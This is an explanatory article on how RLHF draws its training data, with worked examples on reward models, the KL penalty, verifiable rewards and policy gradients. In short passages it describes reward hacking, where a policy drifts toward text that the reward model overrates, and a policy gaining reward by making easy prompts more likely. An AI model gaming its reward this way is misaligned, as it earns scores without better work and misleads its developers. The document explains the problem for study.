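# How RLHF generates its training data: prompts from a dataset, responses from the policy

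## What are the policy, the prompts and the reward in RLHF?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model to produce responses people prefer. Developers apply it after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text across a very large collection of documents. A pretrained model can continue a web page plausibly, but it will not necessarily follow an instruction. In RLHF, developers collect human judgments of the model's responses, fit a second model to those judgments, and use the second model's scores to train the first.

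In that last stage, developers assemble only the inputs, called prompts, before training begins, whereas in most machine learning they also assemble the correct outputs. The model being trained generates the responses as it trains, and each response receives a numerical score, called the reward.

### The language model as a policy

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. Given some text, it assigns every token in the vocabulary a probability of coming next. The probability of a whole response follows by multiplication. For a prompt x and a response y made of tokens y₁ to yₙ,

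π(y|x) = π(y₁|x) × π(y₂|x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ|x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

where the bar means "given". If the three tokens of a short response have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, each computed with the earlier tokens already in place, the response has probability 0.18. Text generation runs along the same chain. The software picks a first token at random according to the first factor, appends it to the prompt, picks a second according to the second factor, and continues to the end. Over many repetitions, each response turns up about as often as the product predicts.

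In reinforcement learning, a policy is a function that maps each state, or situation, to a probability distribution over actions. In the OpenAI paper *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) treated the language model as a policy, with the prompt as the state and the complete response as the action. Their model was a version of GPT-2 with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, and in one task it generated 24 tokens per response. That allows roughly 10¹¹³ different responses to a single prompt, too many to score, so training has to use samples. Before training, they also used a setting called temperature to sharpen the model's distribution, and they took the sharpened distribution as their policy. The policy is therefore the distribution that responses are sampled from, including the effect of sampling settings.

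Treating a whole response as one action makes RLHF simpler than most reinforcement learning. In a video game, each move changes the position from which the player makes the next one, but in standard RLHF the response doesn't affect the next prompt, as Lambert points out in his online textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. One prompt and one response make a complete episode, and the reward applies to the response as a whole. Researchers call this a bandit problem, after the slot machine, where each round has one choice and one payout.

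### Three steps and the data each one takes

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT. The procedure became standard and has three steps.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) comes first. Hired labelers write a good response to each prompt, and training raises the probability that the model gives to those responses. This teaches the model to answer prompts, but good responses are expensive to write, and some qualities, such as tone, are hard to pin down in one correct text. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) observe in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, that people often find it much easier to compare two responses than to write an ideal one.

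The second step takes prompts with ranked responses. A model generates several responses to the same prompt (between four and nine, for InstructGPT) and a labeler ranks them. Developers then fit a reward model to the rankings. This is usually a language model whose final layer they have replaced, so that it takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, r(x, y). The usual fitting rule, the Bradley–Terry model, ties differences in reward to the probability of a preference:

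P(a labeler prefers response a to response b) = σ(r(x, a) − r(x, b)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Two responses with equal rewards each win half the time, and a response whose reward is one point higher wins about 73% of the time. The formula uses only the difference between rewards, so the zero point is arbitrary. Ouyang and colleagues set it so that the labelers' own written answers scored 0 on average.

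Human comparisons are noisy. Ziegler and colleagues chose comparisons because, in early trials, people could not give consistent scores on an absolute scale. But even when picking the best of four texts, the researchers agreed with one another only about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with each other about 73% of the time. When Ouyang and colleagues trained reward models on some groups of labelers and tested them on a group left out, the models predicted that group's preferences about 70% of the time. The reward is therefore an estimate of what a labeler would prefer, with a good deal of error that affects the next step.

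The third step, reinforcement learning, needs only prompts, without human labels. InstructGPT used about 31,000. The policy starts as a copy of the SFT model. It generates a response to a prompt, the reward model scores the response, and an algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring responses more probable. Ouyang and colleagues used proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which limits how far each update can move the policy. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's responses and training a new reward model on them.

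The reward model lets RLHF train the policy on far more responses than humans judge. Ziegler and colleagues found that 5,000 human comparisons were enough to train a model to continue passages in a given style. The reinforcement-learning step used two million prompt-response pairs, or 400 scored responses for every human comparison. Labelers preferred the resulting model's text to the original model's 88% of the time when the target was positive sentiment, and 86% of the time when it was vivid physical description.

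### The objective

Ziegler and colleagues write the goal of the third step as an expected reward:

E[r(x, y)], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π(·|x)

Training looks for the policy π that makes this quantity as large as possible. The symbols read as follows.

- D is the prompt distribution, which gives the probability of drawing each prompt. In practice it is usually a finite dataset in which every prompt is equally likely.
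- The sign ∼ means "sampled from", so x ∼ D is the act of picking a prompt at random.
- π(·|x) is the policy's whole distribution over responses to the prompt x. The dot holds the place where a particular response would go.
- y ∼ π(·|x) is the act of generating one response to that prompt.
- r(x, y) is the reward. It depends on the prompt as well as the response, since a fine answer to one question is a useless answer to another.
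- E is the expectation, the average reward over endless repetitions of both draws.

The prompt is drawn first, and the response depends on it. Together the two draws define a joint distribution over prompt-response pairs. During the third step, the prompts and the reward model usually stay fixed while the policy changes. Many authors write the policy as π_θ, where θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters. Changing θ changes the average reward by altering how often each response appears, while the reward for any given response stays the same.

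### The KL penalty

Maximising a learned reward without restraint tends to go wrong. The reward model is trained on human judgments of a limited range of responses, and optimisation can push the policy outside that range, towards responses that the reward model scores too highly. Liu and colleagues describe the typical symptoms as repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated text that gets high scores from the reward model but not from people. Researchers call this reward hacking or over-optimisation.

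The common remedy is to charge the policy for moving away from a reference model, a frozen copy of an earlier version of itself. Ziegler and colleagues used the pretrained model and Ouyang and colleagues used the SFT model. With π_ref for the reference model, the reward that training maximises becomes

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log(π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x))

The logarithm is zero when the two models give a response the same probability, and positive when the policy has made it more likely. With β = 0.1, a response that has become ten times as likely loses about 0.23 points of reward. The logarithm's average over the policy's own responses is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Training can therefore estimate the penalty from the responses it already generates.

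Ziegler and colleagues gave several reasons for the penalty term. It keeps the policy's responses varied and holds the policy within the range where the reward model is valid. In their style tasks, it also helped define the task, because labelers judged only the style and the penalty kept the text coherent and on topic. In their experiments, loosening the penalty let policies move further from the starting model, and those policies earned higher rewards but wrote less natural text.

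Lambert shows that the best policy under the penalised objective gives each response the reference model's probability multiplied by e raised to the power r(x, y)/β, rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. A large β keeps the policy close to the reference model, while a small β concentrates the probability on the highest-scoring responses. A response with zero probability under the reference model stays at zero, however high its reward.

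### Rewards from an automatic check

For some tasks, a program can replace the reward model by checking the response automatically. *Tulu 3* (2024) calls this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). If a prompt asks for the sum of all primes below 20, the program extracts the final answer from the response and compares it with 77, whatever reasoning came before it. For a programming task, it runs the code against a set of tests. Some RLVR datasets include a reference answer with each prompt, but only the program uses it, and the policy is not trained to reproduce it.

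Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) samples prompts and responses the same way RLHF does. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) defines the RLVR objective with x ∼ D and y ∼ π_θ(·|x), as Ziegler and colleagues did, and restricts the reward to +1 for a correct response and −1 for an incorrect one. Experiments on RLVR are therefore good evidence about the procedure itself, for example about what happens when the responses come from an outdated copy of the policy. This is useful because much recent research uses verifiable tasks.

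They are weaker evidence about learned rewards. In RLHF the main statistical difficulty is inferring a reward from noisy human preferences. Liu and colleagues explain that in RLVR the reward is often cleaner, but correct responses may be rare. A check also captures a narrow idea of quality, and *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) notes that the method does not extend to tasks whose results are hard to verify. In *Tulu 3*, for example, RLVR raised the 8-billion-parameter model's score on grade-school mathematics from 84.3 to 87.6, but its average over all benchmarks rose only from 64.4 to 64.8 and its safety score fell from 87.2 to 85.5.

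Results from training with verifiable rewards may not transfer to training with a learned reward model, and over-optimisation is the clearest case. In *Lecture 10* of his 2026 course, Lambert holds that verifiable rewards are much less prone to it than reward models, and he reports that recent recipes for tool-using models, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3, omit the KL penalty to a reference model. A developer who trains against a learned reward should be cautious about copying these recipes. Over-optimisation can still occur with verifiable rewards. In the *Tulu 3* experiments, a weaker KL penalty let the model drift further from its starting point, and more drift usually brought lower average scores.

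### How the recipes have changed

Few developers now stop at InstructGPT's three steps. According to Lambert's book, practice changed with the rise of reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1, which work through a problem at length before answering. Lambert thinks the clearest public description of a recipe for training such models is the one for DeepSeek-R1, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. DeepSeek centred the training on large-scale RLVR. It then sampled responses from the resulting model, filtered them into a fine-tuning set of about 800,000 examples, and finished with a round of reinforcement learning that mixed verifiable and learned rewards.

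In 2026 several developers added a training stage called multi-teacher on-policy distillation. They first train a separate teacher model for each field, such as mathematics or programming, largely by reinforcement learning. They then combine the teachers' abilities in one student model. The student generates a response to a prompt, and the teacher for the prompt's field supplies its probabilities for each token as the training signal. *Distill What You Trust* (2026) writes the objective with the same two draws as RLHF, a prompt x from D and a response y from π_θ(·|x). According to *Open-MOPD* (2026), the key difference from fine-tuning on texts the teachers wrote beforehand is that the student generates every response.

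Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash, NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 all went through such a stage, though Lambert adds that laboratories are far from unanimous about it. His account has to rely on developers who publish their methods, and the companies behind ChatGPT and Claude have not released full details of theirs.

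## Why is sampling a pair the same as sampling a prompt, then a response?

The objective in the previous section has two draws, a prompt x from D and then a response y from the policy. Ouyang and colleagues wrote the InstructGPT objective with only one. With π_θ for the policy and π_SFT for the SFT model, and without an extra term for pretraining text, it is

E[r(x, y) − β log(π_θ(y|x) / π_SFT(y|x))], with (x, y) ∼ D_π

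The subscript π in D_π shows that the policy writes the responses; they are not stored in a file with the prompts. The text around the equation does not define D_π, but the paper's description of the training environment makes the meaning clear. The environment presents a random customer prompt, waits for a response, returns a reward and ends the episode. The notation can mislead because D stands for stored data elsewhere in the paper. The reward model's loss takes a prompt and two ranked responses from D, the dataset of human comparisons, and the extra term takes finished texts from D_pretrain.

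### One distribution, two draws

Written out in full, D_π is the joint distribution

P_θ(x, y) = D(x) × π_θ(y|x)

The probability of a pair, P_θ(x, y), is defined as the probability of the prompt, D(x), multiplied by the probability that the policy answers that prompt with that response. For any one prompt, the policy's response probabilities add up to one, so summing P_θ(x, y) over all responses gives D(x).

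Now suppose that software picks a prompt with probability D(x) and then generates a response with probability π_θ(y|x). By the multiplication rule, it produces the pair (x, y) with probability D(x) × π_θ(y|x), which is exactly P_θ(x, y). Developers draw the prompt first because they have a list of prompts, which supplies D(x), and a model that continues text, which supplies π_θ(y|x). Every joint distribution also equals the overall probability of y times the probability of x given y, so in principle the response could come first, but nobody has a convenient way to sample in that order.

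The expected reward then splits into two averages:

E[r(x, y)] = Σₓ Σᵧ D(x) π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) = Σₓ D(x) [Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) r(x, y)]

This follows from the definition, because D(x) does not involve y and can move outside the inner sum. The inner sum is then the average reward of the policy's responses to one prompt, and the outer sum averages over prompts. Li, Xu and Yu (2023), in *Policy Optimization in RLHF*, write the objective in this nested form from the start. The same step works for any quantity that depends on the prompt and the response, including the KL penalty.

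Training estimates the double sum with a plain average of the rewards in a batch of sampled pairs. The code doesn't weight rewards by the probability of each pair. Lambert explains in *Lecture 3* of his course that more probable outcomes already appear more often in the batch, so weighting them would count their probability twice.

### A numerical example

In a simple example with no KL penalty, training draws prompt A from the dataset with probability 0.75 and prompt B with probability 0.25. Each prompt has a good response, which earns a reward of 1, and a bad one, which earns 0. "Good" and "bad" can also stand for two groups of responses. The policy gives a good response to A with probability 0.4 and to B with probability 0.8. A later update raises the probability of a good response to A from 0.4 to 0.6.

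| Prompt and response | Reward | Joint probability before the update | Joint probability after the update |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 1 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 |
| A, bad | 0 | 0.75 × 0.6 = 0.45 | 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.30 |
| B, good | 1 | 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.20 | 0.20 |
| B, bad | 0 | 0.25 × 0.2 = 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Expected reward | | 0.50 | 0.65 |

Before the update, adding over pairs gives 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50. Averaging within each prompt first gives 0.75 × 0.4 + 0.25 × 0.8, which is also 0.50.

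The update changes the joint distribution and raises the expected reward to 0.65, but A still accounts for 0.75 of all pairs and B for 0.25. B is the easier prompt, so a policy that could choose its own prompts would reach an expected reward of 0.80 by always picking B, without improving any of its responses. With D fixed, the policy can raise its expected reward only by shifting probability between responses to the same prompt.

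The prompt shares stay constant only when good and bad pairs are counted together. Among the good responses, A's share rises from 60% to about 69%. A developer who keeps only the good responses therefore gets a different mix of prompts, and that mix depends on the policy.

### The same result from the general formula

Most reinforcement learning deals with tasks that have more moving parts. An agent starts in some state, takes an action, and the environment moves to a new state, where the agent acts again. The record of states and actions is a trajectory, τ. Lambert gives its probability as

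p(τ) = ρ₀(s₀) × Πₜ π(aₜ|sₜ) × p(sₜ₊₁|sₜ, aₜ)

Here ρ₀ is the probability of the initial state, π is the policy's probability for each action, and the last factor is the transition probability, the chance that the environment moves to each possible next state. In CartPole, a standard exercise, the state describes a moving cart with a pole balanced on it, the action is a push to one side, and physics determines the next state.

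RLHF fits this formula in two ways. The simpler is the bandit description from the previous section, called a contextual bandit because the player sees some information (here, the prompt) before choosing. The prompt is the initial state and the whole response is the only action, so the formula reduces to D(x) × π_θ(y|x).

The other is a token-level Markov decision process (MDP). In *From r to Q*, Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024) define the state as all the tokens so far, including the prompt, and the action as the next token. The initial-state distribution is the prompt distribution. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. *Dense Reward for Free in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) points out that the state can't be just the latest token, because that leaves out the earlier text.

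Once the policy has chosen a token, the next state is the old text with that token at the end. Only one outcome is possible, so every transition probability is 1:

p(τ) = D(x) × π_θ(y₁|x) × 1 × π_θ(y₂|x, y₁) × 1 × … = D(x) × π_θ(y|x)

The last step uses the chain of token probabilities from the previous section. Suppose that section's three-token response is one of the good responses to A. If we treat the response as a single action, the pair's probability is 0.75 × 0.18 = 0.135. If we sample the response token by token, the pair's probability is still 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.135.

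Because the transitions are deterministic, the policy does not have to learn how the environment behaves. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes this as the main appeal of the bandit view. All the randomness comes from drawing the prompt and sampling the tokens. This changes if the model uses a search engine partway through its response, because the policy does not set the probabilities of the search results that enter the text.

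### What the token-level description adds

The policy picks each token based on a prefix, which is the prompt plus the tokens generated so far. In the three-token response above, the first token has probability 0.5, so the prefix "A plus that token" occurs in 0.75 × 0.5 = 0.375 of episodes. If an update raises the token's probability to 0.8, the prefix occurs in 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.60 of episodes, while the prompt's frequency stays at 0.75. In Lambert's terms, the initial states (the prompts) and the transitions do not depend on θ, but the distribution of states (the prefixes) sampled in training does.

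The policy therefore trains on prefixes it generated, including those with mistakes. If it often begins a solution with a wrong step, training often samples what it does after that step.

The token-level description also requires a way to assign one reward to many tokens. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) describes the usual practice with PPO, in which the last token receives the reward model's score, the other tokens receive zero from the reward model, and each token has its own KL penalty. The total matches the bandit version because the logarithm of a product is the sum of the logarithms. Suppose the reference model gives the three tokens probabilities of 0.25, 0.4 and 0.9, and β is 0.1. The first token has a penalty of about 0.07, and the other two have none. The third token receives the reward of 1, so the total is about 0.93. Scoring the response as a whole, with a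 probability of 0.18 under the policy and 0.09 under the reference model, gives the same total.

The totals match only if training does not discount later rewards, although most reinforcement learning does discount them. With a discount of 1% per token, a reward of 1 at the end of a 100-token response would count for about 0.37, and a short response would earn more than an equally good long one. Lambert reports that almost all RLHF implementations do not discount rewards, because the score applies to the complete response.

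Researchers disagree about whether the algorithm should treat the whole response as one action, as in a bandit problem, or each token as a separate action. *Back to Basics* (2024) favours the bandit view because the reward arrives only at the end of the response. *Dense Reward for Free* objects that this view leaves no room for feedback on individual tokens. Rafailov and colleagues see a contradiction in standard practice, which learns the reward as if for a bandit and then optimises token by token.

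Zhong and colleagues offer evidence that token-level rewards can help. They obtained a reward for each token from a model trained with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy directly on ranked responses, and then ran PPO with those rewards. The resulting model beat ordinary PPO by 7.5 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 4.1 points on Arena-Hard, two benchmarks for chat models, and matched PPO's performance with an eighth of the data. Zhong and colleagues changed the rewards but still generated responses from the policy, so their results bear on how training assigns credit, not on the sampling.

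In *RL in Name Only*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) argue that the token-level MDP reduces to a contextual bandit. They base this on two features of DeepSeek-R1's training setup: the states consist of the model's own past actions, and training divides a single final reward evenly among the tokens. The first feature, together with the deterministic transitions, is enough to make the probabilities in the two descriptions equal. The second concerns learning, and not every algorithm has it. PPO normally uses a separate value model to predict the reward from each prefix, so, as Lambert notes, different tokens in the same response can receive different credit.

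### When the equivalence holds

The sampled pairs follow P_θ only if the prompts come from D and the responses come from π_θ, including any sampling settings. In the numerical example, a batch generated before the update has an expected reward of 0.50, while the updated policy's is 0.65. Real systems often train on slightly outdated responses to save time. Lambert describes an exact match between the policy that generated the responses and the policy being trained as an assumption that holds only approximately in practice.

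The prompt distribution must also not depend on θ. It would if, for example, a user's next message depended on the model's last answer. Drawing x and then y would still sample correctly from the current joint distribution, but changing θ would change the outer average over prompts as well as the inner average over responses. The policy could then gain reward by making easy prompts more likely.

The last condition is that r stays fixed, which matters for comparing policies over time but not for sampling. In some of their runs, Ziegler and colleagues retrained the reward model 19 times while the policy was learning, and each retraining could change the expected reward of an unchanged policy. The KL penalty varies with θ, but by a known formula, and including it does not change how prompts and responses are sampled.

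### Several responses to the same prompt

Many training methods draw one prompt and generate several responses to it. Each prompt-response pair, taken alone, has the distribution P_θ, since its prompt came from D and its response from the policy. The average reward over the group is therefore an unbiased estimate of the expected reward. But the pairs are not independent, because they share a prompt.

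With the original numbers in the example, two independently drawn pairs both contain good responses with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Two responses to one shared prompt are both good with probability 0.75 × 0.4² + 0.25 × 0.8² = 0.28. The second probability is higher because a good first response makes it more likely that the prompt was B, which makes a second good response more likely. Once the prompt is known, the responses are independent. A developer who drew a single prompt and generated a million responses would get an average reward very close to 0.4 or 0.8, not the expected reward of 0.50.

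Ouyang and colleagues had a similar problem when they trained their reward model. A labeler who ranks nine responses to one prompt produces 36 strongly correlated comparisons. When the researchers shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset and treated each as a separate example, the reward model overfitted in a single pass. They solved this by treating all the comparisons from a prompt as one batch element.

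### The dataset and the prompts of deployment

So far D has been the distribution that training draws from, and for it the equivalence is exact. Developers usually care about a different distribution, that of the prompts people will send once the model is in use. Li and colleagues note that nobody knows this distribution, so a finite sample of prompts has to stand in for it.

Suppose users send A three times out of four, and a developer collects 100 of their requests. The sample might easily contain 80 copies of A instead of 75. The original policy's expected reward in training would then be 0.8 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.48, while the true figure for users is 0.50. Generating more responses to these 100 requests would make the estimate more precise but wouldn't bring it closer to 0.50.

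Li and colleagues separate three sources of error: an inaccurate reward model, too few responses per prompt, and too few prompts. More computing power can reduce the second, since the policy can always generate more responses. Reducing the third requires more prompts, but these don't need human labels. One experiment used an artificial task with ten possible actions and human-style comparisons for 50 prompts. Training the policy on only those prompts left its reward 0.323 below the best possible. Adding twice as many unlabelled prompts reduced the gap to 0.197, and adding ten times as many reduced it to 0.186. The task is far simpler than language, and the extra prompts came from the same distribution as the test prompts, which a developer can't count on.

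InstructGPT's prompts differed from deployment prompts in source and mix as well as number. Ouyang and colleagues took them from customers who used a web interface called the Playground, and excluded data from customers who had built the model into their own products. They removed near-duplicates that shared a long opening and kept at most 200 prompts per user, so heavy users made up a smaller share than in real traffic. The main test used prompts from customers who had supplied no training data, which checks whether the results carry over to new people. They also tested on prompts that customers had sent to the older GPT-3 models, and labelers' preferences between the models stayed much the same.

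## How can prompts without answers train a model?

The reinforcement-learning step has no correct answers to compare the policy's responses with, only scores. A score measures one response and doesn't show what a better one would look like. Training therefore uses a calculation called the policy gradient to estimate, from many scored responses, how to change the policy's parameters.

### What a prompt-only dataset contains

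Ouyang and colleagues sorted InstructGPT's training prompts into three datasets, one for each step.

| Step | Training prompts | From labelers | From customers | Human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12,725 | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written response to each prompt |
| Reward model | 33,207 | 6,623 | 26,584 | A ranking of four to nine responses to each prompt |
| Reinforcement learning | 31,144 | 0 | 31,144 | None |

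About half the prompts in the reinforcement-learning dataset had 62 tokens or fewer. One example, which the researchers made up to resemble real requests, is "List five ideas for how to regain enthusiasm for my career". For a prompt like this, the dataset contains only the prompt, without an answer.

InstructGPT's training ran for about 256,000 episodes, each with one prompt and one response. The dataset had 31,144 prompts, so training used each one roughly eight times. The policy generated a new response each time, so reusing a prompt did not repeat an earlier training example.

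Developers still work this way. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team at Amazon trained an open model in eight stages, ending with RLHF. The team took 75,815 prompts from HH-RLHF, a public dataset that pairs each prompt with a preferred and a rejected response. They used these stored responses to screen and analyse the data before training, but not to train the policy. During training, the policy generated its own responses and a publicly available reward model scored them. The model's win rate on Arena-Hard v2 rose from 83.1% to 89.1% on hard prompts and from 38.6% to 53.0% on creative writing. A language model judged the comparisons, so the gains are only indirect evidence about human preferences.

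Many reinforcement learning datasets include information with the prompts that helps calculate the reward. *Olmo 3* (2025) documents a set of 104,869 prompts for a reasoning model. The mathematics problems come with a reference answer, the programming problems with test cases, and the instruction-following prompts with constraints that a program can check. Some chat prompts have a reference answer for a judging model to use, and others have none. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) similarly has one reference answer for each mathematics or web question and none for chat prompts.

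Another option is a rubric, a list of weighted criteria for judging responses to one prompt. *RISE-RL* (2026) used 86,355 prompts with rubrics for reinforcement learning, and none of the prompts needed a reference response. The supervised model in the same experiments needed 26,194 finished responses.

### From expected reward to a gradient

The gradient of the expected reward, written ∇J(θ), lists how fast the expected reward changes as each parameter of the policy increases. A small step in the direction of the gradient raises the expected reward. The derivation starts from the double sum in the previous section:

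J(θ) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) r(x, y)

Only π_θ(y|x) contains θ. The prompt probabilities come from the dataset, and the reward of any particular response is a fixed number. Differentiating therefore gives

∇J(θ) = Σₓ D(x) Σᵧ r(x, y) ∇π_θ(y|x)

This formula is correct but impossible to use directly, because the inner sum runs over every possible response, and even Ziegler and colleagues' short task had about 10¹¹³ of them. We can't yet estimate the sum by sampling either. An average over sampled responses estimates a sum in which each term is multiplied by the response's probability, but here each term is multiplied by the derivative of that probability instead.

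A standard rule of calculus brings it back. The derivative of log f is the derivative of f divided by f, so

∇π_θ(y|x) = π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

Lambert and many others call this the log-derivative trick. Substituting it into the sum gives

∇J(θ) = Σₓ Σᵧ D(x) π_θ(y|x) r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)

and since D(x) π_θ(y|x) is the joint probability of the pair,

∇J(θ) = E[r(x, y) ∇log π_θ(y|x)], with x ∼ D and y ∼ π_θ(·|x)

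The gradient is now an average over the prompt-response pairs that training already samples, and its formula doesn't include a correct answer. For each pair, ∇log π_θ(y|x) is the direction to move the parameters to make that response more probable. The reward sets how far to move, and a negative reward reverses the direction.

Lambert derives the same result from the probability of the whole episode, which shows more directly what happens to the prompts. The logarithm of the joint probability is

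log P_θ(x, y) = log D(x) + log π_θ(y|x)

and the first term has no θ in it, so its gradient is zero. Training doesn't need to know D(x) as a number, because drawing prompts from the dataset is enough. The prompt distribution still affects the result, since a prompt that turns up twice as often contributes twice as many terms to the average. But no term rewards the policy for predicting the text of a prompt, and in code a mask removes the prompt's tokens from the calculation.

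The software doesn't have to differentiate the reward model either. The reward model's score enters the formula as a multiplier, so the software only has to differentiate the policy's log-probabilities, which it can do token by token. It never has to calculate how the score would change with a tiny change in the text, and no such calculation is possible, because text consists of separate tokens and can't change by arbitrarily small amounts. Because the reward isn't differentiated, the formula works equally well when the reward comes from a program that runs test cases or from a person.

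### The gradient in the numerical example

In the running example, the policy gives a good response to prompt A with probability 0.4 and to prompt B with probability 0.8. Suppose that the policy has one adjustable number, or logit, for each prompt, and that the probability of a good response is p = σ(z), where z is the logit. The slope of σ is p(1 − p). The expected reward is 0.75 times p for A plus 0.25 times p for B, so the exact gradient is

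- 0.75 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A's logit, and
- 0.25 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B's logit.

The gradient is larger for A because A comes up more often and its responses are a more even mix of good and bad. If training adds the gradient to the two logits, the probability of a good response rises from 0.400 to about 0.444 for A and from 0.800 to about 0.806 for B. The expected reward rises from 0.50 to about 0.535.

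A real system can't calculate the true gradient exactly, so it has to sample. The log-probability of a good response has slope 1 − p, and that of a bad response has slope −p. In 30% of episodes, training draws A and a good response, and the formula adds 1 × 0.6 = 0.6 to A's logit. In 20%, it draws B and a good response, and the formula adds 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 to B's logit. In the remaining half, the response is bad, so the reward is zero and nothing changes. No single update equals the true gradient, but the average updates do, with 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.18 for A and 0.20 × 0.2 = 0.04 for B.

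### Subtracting a baseline

Sampled updates can be much noisier than this, because a learned reward has no natural zero. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang and colleagues report that the reward model gave the preferred responses in HH-RLHF an average score of −4.23 and the rejected ones −8.41. Suppose the rewards in the example were −4 for a good response and −5 for a bad one, instead of 1 and 0. A good response to A would then change A's logit by −4 × 0.6 = −2.4, making good responses less likely. A bad response would change it by −5 × (−0.4) = 2.0, making good responses more likely. The average change is still 0.30 × (−2.4) + 0.45 × 2.0 = 0.18, but because the individual updates point in opposite directions, training would need a very large batch to get a usable estimate.

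The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline b(x), a reference reward for the prompt. The difference r(x, y) − b(x) is the advantage, and it takes the place of the reward in the formula. This leaves the average gradient unchanged. For any one prompt, the baseline contributes

Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) b(x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = b(x) Σᵧ ∇π_θ(y|x) = b(x) ∇[Σᵧ π_θ(y|x)] = b(x) ∇1 = 0

The first step uses the log-derivative rule in reverse. The last step holds because the probabilities of all responses add up to one for any θ, and the gradient of a constant is zero. b(x) must be the same for every response to the prompt so that it can be moved outside the sum.

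A natural choice is the policy's average reward on the prompt, which is 0.4 for A and 0.8 for B. The table compares the updates with the original rewards of 1 and 0.

| Sampled pair | Probability | Update without baseline | Update with baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, good | 0.30 | 1 × 0.6 = 0.60 | 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36 |
| A, bad | 0.45 | 0 × (−0.4) = 0 | −0.4 × (−0.4) = 0.16 |
| B, good | 0.20 | 1 × 0.2 = 0.20 | 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04 |
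| B, bad | 0.05 | 0 × (−0.8) = 0 | −0.8 × (−0.8) = 0.64 |
| Average for A's logit | | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Average for B's logit | | 0.04 | 0.04 |

With the baseline, bad responses also carry information, and every update to either logit is positive. Rewards of −4 and −5 would produce the same column of updates, because the baseline would shift with them. The variances of the two logits' updates add up to 0.082 without the baseline and 0.037 with it. For B alone, however, the variance rises from 0.006 to 0.019, because the rare bad response now causes a large update. The average reward is a convenient baseline that usually reduces noise, but it does not minimise the noise for every prompt.

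### Why the KL penalty can count as reward

The derivation assumed that the reward of a given response doesn't depend on θ. The KL penalty breaks this assumption, because it contains β times the logarithm of the policy's own probability for the response. Differentiating the expected value of the penalised reward R(x, y) therefore produces an extra term, the average of ∇R over the policy's responses. For each prompt it equals

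−β Σᵧ π_θ(y|x) ∇log π_θ(y|x) = −β ∇1 = 0

which vanishes for the same reason as the baseline's contribution. Training can therefore calculate the penalty for each sampled response, subtract it from the reward model's score and treat the result as an ordinary number. Ouyang and colleagues did this with β = 0.02.

In the example, suppose the reference model is the original policy and an update has raised the probability of a good response to A from 0.4 to 0.6. If β = 0.1 and "good" and "bad" are each a single response, the good response now has a penalty of 0.1 × log(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.04, which lowers its reward from 1 to 0.96. The bad response is now less likely than under the reference model, so its reward rises from 0 to 0.04. The gap between the two rewards shrinks from 1 to 0.92, which slightly weakens the push towards the good response.

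### The training loop

Put together, one round of training has six steps. The figures are those of InstructGPT.

1. **Draw prompts.** The software picks a batch of 512 prompts from the dataset.
2. **Generate.** The current policy writes a response of at most about 1,000 tokens to each prompt. The sampling temperature is 1, which leaves the policy's probabilities as they are.
3. **Score.** The reward model gives each finished response a number. The frozen reference model calculates the probability of the same text, which supplies the KL penalty.
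4. **Compute advantages.** The algorithm subtracts a baseline from each penalised reward.
5. **Update.** The software multiplies each response's advantage by the gradient of its log-probability, averages the results and changes the policy's parameters. For InstructGPT it split the batch into eight parts and made one update with each. PPO can also reuse a batch for several updates, within limits.
6. **Discard.** The responses have served their purpose, and the next round starts with new prompts and the updated policy. The prompts stay in the dataset for later rounds.

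With 512 episodes in a round, 256,000 episodes amount to 500 rounds.

Generation usually takes most of the time, because the policy has to write each response one token at a time. In a representative run from *Olmo 3*, a step took about 1,000 seconds, of which training itself took only 125. The reasoning models' responses averaged more than 10,000 tokens, and the 32-billion-parameter model needed 20 groups of processors for generation and 8 for training. Using prompts without written answers saves human labour, but generating the responses takes computing time.

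### How PPO, RLOO and GRPO obtain the baseline

The policy's true average reward on a prompt is unknown, so every algorithm has to estimate it. PPO estimates it with a value model, and corrects that model after each batch by comparing its predictions with the actual rewards. If the predicted reward drops sharply after a step in a solution, that step gets a negative advantage even if the response recovers later.

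Using a value model means storing and training another large model. Ouyang and colleagues used a value model with 6 billion parameters for policies of every size, starting it as a copy of the reward model. According to Lambert, researchers have not settled on the best way to train value models from language models, which is partly why methods without them are popular.

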